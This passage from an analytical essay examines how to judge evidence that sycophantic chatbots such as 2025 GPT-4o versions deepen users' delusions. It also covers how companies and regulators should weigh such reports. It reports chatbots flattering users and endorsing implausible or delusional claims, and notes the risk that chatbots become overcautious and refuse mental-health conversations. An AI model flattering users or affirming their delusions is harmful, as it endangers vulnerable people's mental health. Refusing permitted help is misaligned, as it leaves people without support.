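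Researchers could ask hospitals to identify patients who had a first psychotic episode and used ChatGPT, then ask those patients for permission to examine their chat logs. For each patient, OpenAI would find several users who stayed well, lived in the same country, and were similar in age, time since opening an account and amount of use. The researchers would compare what ChatGPT did in the weeks before the patient fell ill with what it did in the same weeks for the matched users.

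Suppose there are 200 patients and 800 matched users. The chatbot often endorsed implausible claims to 80 of the patients and 160 of the others:

odds ratio = (80 / 120) / (160 / 640) ≈ 2.7

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 3.7 (ignoring the matching, which a real analysis would account for). An association this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance. The study wouldn't show how common the illness is, because the researchers chose how many patients and healthy users to include.

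The comparison would also be easy to misread, because a chatbot can endorse a delusion only if the user expresses one. Patients' chats would therefore show more endorsement even if it did them no harm. Researchers should look only at messages from before the first sign of illness. Better still, they could study the effect of something the user neither chose nor influenced, such as which version of the model the company provided that week.

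If flattery harms people partly by keeping them talking late into the night, matching patients with users who talked just as long would leave that part of the harm out of the comparison. The researchers could instead match on hours of use from several months earlier.

The cases should come from hospitals rather than from a support group such as the Human Line Project. People who have heard that flattery is supposed to be dangerous are more likely to contact the group if their own chatbot flattered them, so the volunteers' chats would contain more flattery than the matched users' chats even if flattery had no effect on anyone's health.

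Consent is hard to arrange for both groups. Patients can't always give it while they are psychotic, so researchers would have to ask again after recovery. If a patient had died, the family would have to decide. Healthy users also have reasons to refuse strangers access to their conversations. Researchers could reduce the intrusion by publishing their analysis in advance, running it on the company's own computers and releasing only the totals. Someone independent would still have to choose the matched users and check that the company had supplied all the logs. The design also depends on the companies' help, and Tech Policy Press blames much of the lack of knowledge in this area on deliberate secrecy by large technology companies.

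UCSF announced in January 2026 that its psychiatrists and researchers at Stanford would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, hoping to find markers in the logs that warn of a crisis. The study was due to start later that year. It would combine diagnoses and conversations for the same people, which neither OpenAI nor the hospitals' own searches could do. The researchers would also need logs from similar people who stayed well to find out whether a marker is specific to people who fall ill.

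Companies can unintentionally create further evidence when they introduce a change to some users before others. Suppose one country gets a new model in April and another gets it in June. Between March and May, cases among heavy users rise from 10 to 16 per million in the first country and from 12 to 13 in the second. The new model's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or five cases per million, assuming cases would have risen equally in both countries without the change. The comparison would be unreliable if a newspaper story appeared in only one country or if users could choose their own model.

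### Did flattering versions of GPT-4o cause more delusions?

These methods could help test whether the overly flattering versions of GPT-4o from spring 2025 led to more delusion-related harm than a less flattering model would have, a question that comes up in many of the reports.

Most of the 86 dated cases in the Human Line Project's reports began between April and September 2025. But the project's form was open only from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026, which could produce much the same pattern by itself.

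Suppose that six people fall ill every month, so the danger never changes. One of them would fill in the form after one month, another after two, and so on up to six. The form is open only from the start of August to the end of January, and anyone who would have filled it in before or after that is not counted.

| Onset in 2025 | People who fall ill | People who fill in the form |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 18 | 3 |
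| April to June | 18 | 12 |
| July to September | 18 | 15 |
| October to December | 18 | 6 |

Three out of four reports would describe an illness that began between April and September, even though the same number of people fell ill in every quarter. The apparent decline at the end of the year would also be false, because many of the people who fell ill then would not yet have reported it. The real delays are unknown, but this example shows that a peak in those months is weak evidence of a change in the chatbot.

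More than half the reports also have no dates, and Morrin and colleagues present the dated cases for all chatbots together. If the people who used other companies' products also fell ill mostly in mid-2025, GPT-4o couldn't be the main reason for the peak. Among the 64 people whose length of use was known, the median was 12 months, so many had probably used a chatbot for some time before the spring of 2025. That fits equally well with a product that suddenly became worse and with a danger that builds up slowly.

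Incident databases are even less suited to the question. Allmendinger and colleagues knew when the harm began for fewer than half of their 9,001 incidents. Where they knew both dates, the database's date was typically 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of incidents it was at least 485 days after. Sorting entries by the database's date could easily put a delusion in September 2025, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, when it actually began in May.

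Hospital records don't have the support group's selection effects, but their timing is too coarse to link cases to the versions in question. Most of the 28 cases in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* date from after May 2024, a period that includes the ten months before those versions. The search term "ChatGPT" matched only 53.6 per cent of these patients, so the product may be unknown in many of the other cases. The Danish search ended in June 2025, before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

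The volunteered logs also can't show whether GPT-4o was more harmful than other models, because it was ChatGPT's default for so long that it would appear often in them anyway. The best evidence comes from the experiments, in which GPT-4o endorsed delusions far more than GPT-5.2 did in long conversations, and flattering or warm chatbots shifted volunteers' beliefs. These results make it plausible that a more flattering model would harm more people, but they don't measure how many, and some of the tests used the original GPT-4o instead of the 2025 versions.

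### Growing use, memory and publicity

At about the same time, the number of users was also growing, press coverage was encouraging people to report harm, and ChatGPT's new memory of earlier conversations meant a delusion could carry over from one chat to the next.

GPT-4o may not be the whole explanation, because potentially distorting conversations also rose during 2025 among user-rated chats with Claude, another company's model. Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* reports that the researchers said they "can't pinpoint why". If that rise was real, and not just a change in which chats people rated, something other than GPT-4o must have caused it, and the same cause may also have affected ChatGPT.

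The arrival of GPT-5 in August 2025 offers the best opportunity to separate these explanations. The default model changed suddenly, while the memory feature remained, use continued to grow and press coverage continued. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What should have happened after the switch to GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Flattering versions of GPT-4o | New cases per user fall, except among people who go back to GPT-4o |
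| Growing use | New cases keep rising, but cases per user stay level |
| Memory | New cases per user stay high, mainly among people with the feature switched on |
| Publicity | Reports keep rising, including reports of old cases, but new cases per user don't change |

More than one explanation may be right. A chatbot that both flatters users and remembers every earlier conversation could do more harm than one that does only one of these, so researchers would need to compare users of chatbots with both traits, each trait alone, and neither.

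### How far belief should move

The claim that the flattering versions made delusion-related harm worse for at least some users is more modest than the claim that they caused most of the peak in the support group's dated cases, so the two need separate answers.

Suppose somebody initially gives the modest claim a probability of 50 per cent. The experimental results might be three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. The support group's reports and the volunteered logs come from many of the same people, so they should count as one source, with a ratio of perhaps 1.5. The timing of the hospital cases adds very little, with a ratio of perhaps 1.1. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 5, which raises the probability to 83 per cent.

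The same person could easily overestimate the probability by treating the support group's reports, the logs and the press cases as three independent sources. With a ratio of 3 for each, adding the experiments would give a combined ratio of 81 and a probability of nearly 99 per cent. Most of the increase would come from counting the same victims more than once.

The ambitious claim should gain much less. A reader who gives it a probability of 25 per cent might assign a ratio of 1.2 to the onset dates, 1.5 to the experiments and 0.7 to the rise in worrying conversations with Claude. Multiplying these gives 1.26, which raises the probability only to about 30 per cent. These ratios are rough judgments, and other readers could reasonably choose different ones. But the onset dates would need a much higher ratio to make the claim likely, and that is hard to justify given when the form opened and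 closed.

OpenAI could settle much of this with data it probably already has. Its estimate of 0.07 per cent for signs of psychosis or mania covers only the period after the switch to GPT-5. If it still has the logs, it could run the same detector on a random sample of conversations from each week of 2025 and publish the results by model version, hours of use and memory setting. A sharp fall in August among otherwise similar users would be strong evidence that the flattering versions were harmful. If the share stayed the same, the case against those versions would be considerably weaker.

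Randomised tests would be better still. Companies often try an update on a random selection of users before releasing it to everybody. If OpenAI did this with the flattering versions, it has two groups that differed only in which model they used. If each group had a million people and the detector flagged 0.07 per cent of those using the older model, or about 700, an increase of about 15 per cent in the other group would be large enough to detect. Such a rise would show only that more people displayed signs of psychosis or mania while chatting. To find out whether more of them became ill, researchers would have to link both groups to hospital records that include the date each patient's symptoms began.

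## How much weight reports should carry in safety decisions

Randomised tests linked to hospital records could take years, and companies and governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. How much evidence they need depends on the decision. A few credible reports can justify a warning, which a company can add easily and remove quickly, but may be far too weak to justify withdrawing a model that millions of people find useful.

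### The expected-cost rule

Decision theorists compare what a measure costs with the loss it can be expected to prevent:

act if: probability of harm × loss prevented > cost of acting

The probability of harm is the probability that the system really causes the harm in question. The loss prevented is what the measure would avert if so, which is usually less than the whole harm. The cost includes anything that users lose as well as the company's expenses. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile:

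break-even probability = cost of acting / loss prevented

Suppose a company receives 20 reports that its chatbot deepens users' delusions, four of them with authenticated logs. Its safety team estimates a 25 per cent chance that the chatbot causes 500 additional psychiatric crises a month, and a 75 per cent chance that it causes none. The team values each crisis at $100,000, to cover treatment, lost earnings and suffering, so the possible loss is $50 million a month.

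A warning with a link to crisis services might prevent a tenth of the crises, at a cost of $300,000 a month. Withdrawing the model might prevent nine tenths rather than all of them, since some users would have the same conversations with another chatbot. Withdrawal would cost the company $10 million a month in revenue. It would also leave a million satisfied users worse off by $20 each, because the alternatives suit them less well.

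| Measure | Loss prevented if the harm is real | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Break-even probability | Act at 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | $5 million | $1.25 million | $0.3 million | 6% | Yes |
| Withdrawal | $45 million | $11.25 million | $30 million | 67% | No |

More reports might not change either decision. If a newspaper story brings in another 20, with a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability rises only from 25 to 33 per cent. A comparison of illness rates between two versions of the model might have a ratio of 10, which would raise the probability from 25 to 77 per cent and justify withdrawal.

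People whom the chatbot helps have no reason to report it, so a company that relies on reports alone tends to overlook them. If the company left out the $20 million that withdrawal would cost these people, the break-even probability for withdrawal would fall to 22 per cent and the company would withdraw the model. If the chatbot also prevents 100 crises a month by persuading people to seek help, the full cost of withdrawal rises to $40 million and the break-even probability to 89 per cent.

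Surveys can supply some of this missing information because, unlike harm registers, they can record benefits as well as harms. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a national survey of teenagers. Nearly 40 per cent of those who used AI companions said they had applied social skills practised with the chatbot to real relationships, and around a third had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

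The rule also gives different results depending on whose losses count. Patients and their families bear most of the losses from a psychiatric crisis. If the company bore a tenth of the total through lawsuits and bad publicity, withdrawal would save it at most $4.5 million a month and cost it $10 million. Withdrawal would then be unprofitable even if the company were certain that its chatbot was causing the crises, which is a good reason not to leave such decisions entirely to companies.

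### The value of waiting

Waiting is worthwhile if better data could arrive soon enough to change the decision. Suppose a one-month investigation costing $1 million would establish for certain whether the chatbot causes the crises. If it does, the company would withdraw the model for the other 11 months of the year, at a net gain of $15 million a month, or $165 million. A 25 per cent chance of that gain is worth about $41 million, so the company should investigate. (The warning would reduce the gain a little.)

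The company can withdraw the model while it investigates. If the probability based on the reports were 80 per cent, withdrawal would prevent an expected $36 million of harm a month at a cost of $30 million. The company should then withdraw the model at once and restore it if the investigation clears it. This assumes that the decision is easy to reverse, and a law is harder to reverse than a software setting.

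An investigation has no value if no possible result would change the decision. Someone who recommends waiting for more evidence is therefore recommending inaction unless they can name the study, when its results are due and what result would persuade them to act.

### OpenAI's April 2025 rollback

OpenAI overruled weak evidence of a problem with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then within days acted on evidence that was only somewhat stronger (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The update did well on most of the company's prepared tests, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

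The favourable results deserved less weight than they received. The A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often like flattery. Suppose users prefer 60 per cent of sound updates and 80 per cent of overly flattering ones. A good test result is then weak evidence that an update is too flattering. The update had also added users' ratings to the training signals, so the A/B test partly measured what the training had rewarded.

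By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and other early signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

Nobody had shown that the GPT‑4o update had made anyone ill, but the expected-cost rule did not require such proof. OpenAI had an earlier version ready, so rolling back the update meant losing only its improvements. The company had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small probability of harm justified the rollback. Delaying the launch would have been just as easy and would have spared those users the update altogether. The rollback prevented only part of the possible harm, because the restored version was also too sycophantic, as Altman acknowledged.

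OpenAI has since promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. This is sensible, but one case in which testers were right doesn't show how reliable their unease is. OpenAI doesn't say how many updates felt wrong to somebody but proved harmless. If testers object to half of all updates, their objections contain little information.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

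Excluding a whole group of users costs much more than delaying an update. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected about 10 per cent of the app's 20 million users to leave, which would be two million people. (Other estimates of the app's size are higher.)

When Character.AI announced that it would ban minors from open-ended chat, it cited news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. Harrison Dupré pointed out in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the company cited no internal safety research. It also did not mention the lawsuits against it, including one by Megan Garcia, who alleges that its chatbots caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. News reports and lawsuits can establish that some teenagers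 came to serious harm, but not that open-ended chat does two million teenagers more harm than good.

A better argument for the limit depends on what teenagers would use instead. JCOTS describes a study that simulated adolescents in crisis on 25 chatbots. General-purpose chatbots replied appropriately more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent for companion chatbots. A teenager who moves from Character.AI to ChatGPT may therefore be safer, even if they chat just as much, but one who moves to a more obscure companion app may not be. Because the crises were simulated, the study can't show how many injuries the limit would prevent.

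Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Garcia, called the limit a step in the right direction but objected that it leaves in place the design features that foster dependence, which affect adults too. Her objection is reasonable, since changing those features would harm satisfied users less than excluding them and might protect more people. Character.AI could also have introduced the limit in some countries a few months early and surveyed teenagers there and elsewhere, which would have given it some evidence of whether the limit made teenagers better off.

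### The letter from 42 attorneys general

In December 2025, 42 US Attorneys General (2025) wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other chatbot companies with 16 demands and a deadline of 16 January. They listed several deaths, a murder-suicide, domestic violence, poisonings and hospital admissions for psychosis. Most of their evidence was news coverage, but they also cited a court order in Garcia's case, tests of child accounts by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, and complaints to their own offices. Their evidence for the "incidents of poisoning" was a single medical case report.

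This is enough to show that serious harm has followed chatbot use and that some chatbots have behaved very badly towards accounts registered to children. The letter also claims that the harm "continues to grow", which a list of news stories can't show.

The letter's demands call for different standards of evidence because some are much more burdensome than others. Complaint channels, published complaint statistics and independent audits are fairly cheap and would produce some of the missing data, so the cases in the letter are enough to justify them. The attorneys general also want companies to recall a product if they cannot stem its dangerous outputs. Justifying that demand requires much stronger evidence, including an estimate of what users would lose.

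One of the letter's demands looks easy to meet but would probably fail because of its wording. Companies would have to notify users directly after exposure to potentially harmful "sycophantic or delusional outputs". The letter defines a delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead, including replies that make the chatbot seem human. On a broad reading, nearly every regular user would receive these notices, and most would soon start ignoring them.

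### The chatbot laws of 2026

State legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Many follow California's SB 243, a 2025 law. They typically require reminders that the chatbot isn't human, procedures for users who mention suicide, extra protection for minors, and reports on safety measures and adverse incidents.

JCOTS acknowledges that there is little scientific support for causal links between design features and harm across the population, but still recommends legislation because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies have not done enough voluntarily. Its sources include press accounts, lawsuits, and the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. It repeats one of that study's two conflicting figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence without mentioning the other, and a doubtful figure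 can easily end up influencing a law this way.

The emphasis on minors also has a legal cause. A White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS says several states focused on minors for this reason, though it found documented harm among both adults and minors. The number of laws about children is therefore not evidence that chatbots mainly endanger children.

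Procedures for suicidal users easily pass the expected-cost rule. They are feasible, since several large companies have already adopted some, and referring a user to a crisis line imposes little burden. Reminders that the chatbot isn't human also impose little burden, but it is unclear whether they would prevent delusions. A user who thinks a company is imprisoning a conscious being may take the reminder as further proof. Age checks have a greater downside because they can require companies to collect more data about the children the checks are meant to protect.

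JCOTS recommends reviewing, after one year, the data that any new Virginia law produces. Such reviews make early legislation easier to defend, because legislators can correct a measure that does not work.

### Acting early or waiting

Supporters of early action argue that people are harmed while officials wait. According to 404 Media, 44 attorneys general wrote in an earlier letter, in August 2025, that social media had hurt children partly because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough". JCOTS draws a similar lesson, citing the researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who argue that companies in several industries have delayed accountability by using the difficulty of getting scientific answers.

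This argument is strongest where companies control the evidence. If regulators always wait for proof and only a company can supply it, the company can postpone regulation by publishing nothing. Regulators have also restricted other unsafe products based on documented harm to individuals, without waiting for an estimate of the average effect.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that sweeping disclosure rules can burden companies without producing useful information. Thierer would limit them to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. This concern was about a national incident database, but it applies more strongly to rules about what chatbots may say. JCOTS cites a survey in which 13.1 per cent of young Americans, or about 5.4 million people,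 used generative AI for mental health advice. If a badly written law led chatbots to refuse such conversations, some of these people might get no help, and harm registers would not record them.

The example of social media also supports early action less than the attorneys general suggest. A 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and studies, cited by JCOTS, found only a small negative correlation between technology use and adolescents' wellbeing, and much of the research was poor. A small average correlation can hide severe harm to a few people, but it counts against measures that restrict everyone.

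The case for acting early is therefore stronger for crisis procedures, data disclosure and changes that a company can quickly undo. Waiting is usually better for bans and permanent withdrawals, if someone with access to the logs is already collecting the evidence.

### Gamed reports and withheld logs

A rule based on the number of reports is easy to manipulate. If a regulator suspended every chatbot that attracted 50 reports in a month, a competitor or a campaign could send in 50. ChatGPT has so many users that it would probably reach 50 by coincidence, while a dangerous app with 10,000 users might never do so. It would be safer to base suspensions on cases that somebody has checked, for example against an authenticated log and a medical record.

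In a lawsuit, the family's lawyer has a reason to exaggerate the chatbot's role, and the company's lawyer has a reason to exaggerate how ill the victim already was. Thierer warns that incident reporting could lead to lawsuits, which might encourage companies to record less. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, replies that a company can defend itself better if its records show that it investigated and fixed problems. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

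Official documents can also amplify a single case. The death of Garcia's son appears in the attorneys general's letter, JCOTS's report and coverage of Character.AI's decision, so these are not three separate warnings.

Companies can make the opposite mistake by dismissing reports as anecdotes while they hold the only logs that could test them. A company's failure to publish an analysis of those logs is sometimes evidence of harm. Suppose a company would publish a reassuring analysis 60 per cent of the time if its chatbot were harmless, but could produce one only 10 per cent of the time if it were harmful. The probability of silence is then 40 per cent for a harmless chatbot and 90 per cent for a harmful one, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Silence would raise a 25 per cent probability of harm to 43 per cent. If privacy rules or cautious lawyers would keep most companies with harmless chatbots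 silent too, the ratio would be close to 1 and silence would be weak evidence.

A company's refusal to answer is more informative when a regulator has asked a precise question that the company can legally answer. The EU's AI Office can now demand information from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and impose fines, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the EU's recent amendments. Most American states have no comparable technical agency.

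### What reporting laws would repair

Mandatory reporting can reveal cases that companies know about but don't disclose. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement of people's rights or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could obscure the cause.

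Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The postponement applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

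Even then, Article 73 will do more for rejected job applicants than for most chatbot users, because general chatbots are not usually high-risk systems under the Act. Article 55, which the amending law did not delay, is more relevant to chatbots. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. But Mengesha and colleagues note that neither article obliges officials to combine or publish the reports, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

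Two state laws, California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act, cover only catastrophes and loss of control at leading developers. They could improve the evidence on misbehaving agents, much of which now comes from posts on X, but they do not cover cases in which a user develops psychosis.

A Virginia bill, SB 796, deals more directly with the kinds of harm discussed here. It would have required chatbot operators with at least 500,000 monthly users to report any known death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to the chatbot within 15 days. Legislators sent it to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study instead of passing it.

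Researchers have proposed broader systems. Wei and Heim set out seven choices that designers have to make:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability
- who submits and receives reports
- whether the system covers safety, rights or security
- whether it includes hazards and near misses as well as actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
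- what the recipient does next

They recommend separate channels for people who know different things. The US aviation regulator, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, technicians and flight attendants. In an emergency department study they cite, staff identified the most new incidents, but patients and families added others. A similar reporting system for chatbots might have one channel for users and relatives, another for psychiatrists and a confidential one for company employees.

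In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining three kinds of reporting: compulsory reports by companies, voluntary reports by professionals and others, and reports by the public and journalists. Each kind is incomplete on its own. Compulsory reporting leaves out any incident that falls outside the law's definitions, and voluntary reporting in healthcare has missed incidents and produced data that researchers cannot compare. Dixon and Frase also recommend a common reporting form and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, much as accident boards do in transport.

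| Law or design | What it would repair | What it would leave unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Companies' silence about serious harm from high-risk systems | Most chatbot cases, and harm that companies never hear about |
| Article 55 | Companies' silence about serious harm from the most capable models | Less serious harm, and the lack of public data |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Missing reports of catastrophes and loss of control at leading developers | Injuries to individual users, and the lack of public data |
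| Wei and Heim | Dependence on one type of reporter, and fear of punishment | Unknown exposure, unless companies must disclose it |
| Dixon and Frase | Incompatible records and uninvestigated causes | Unknown exposure, unless the common form asks for it |

Of these designs, CSET's would help most with chatbots, because an investigator with legal powers could obtain the logs and, with consent, the medical records. Its three channels would still produce counts, not rates, so the law should also require companies to publish how many people use each model version and for how long. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation more because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile.

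### Evidence for each decision

The table gives the minimum evidence needed in typical cases. Less is enough for a measure that takes unusually little money or effort, but more is needed if the measure would take away something valuable.

| Decision | Minimum evidence | What reports contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | One credible report of serious harm, or several vaguer ones that agree | Often enough alone |
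| Add a warning or a crisis referral | A few independent reports and a plausible mechanism | Most of the case, and what the warning should cover |
| Delay or reverse an update | Unease among testers or a sudden rise in complaints, if a safer version is available | An early alarm |
| Require companies to disclose incidents and usage | Proof that serious harm occurs and that public records miss much of it | Proof that the harm occurs |
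| Change a behaviour, such as claims of sentience | Authenticated logs that show it, and tests in which the change reduces it | Which behaviour to test |
| Exclude a group, such as minors | Evidence of greater risk in that group, and a survey that includes users who benefit | How severe the worst cases are |
| Withdraw a model permanently | A comparison of outcomes with another version or with similar non-users, and an estimate of lost benefits | Cases to investigate, but no rate |
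| Declare a product safe, or rank companies by safety | Measured exposure and complete counts of harm for each product | Almost nothing, except to refute a claim that harm never happens |
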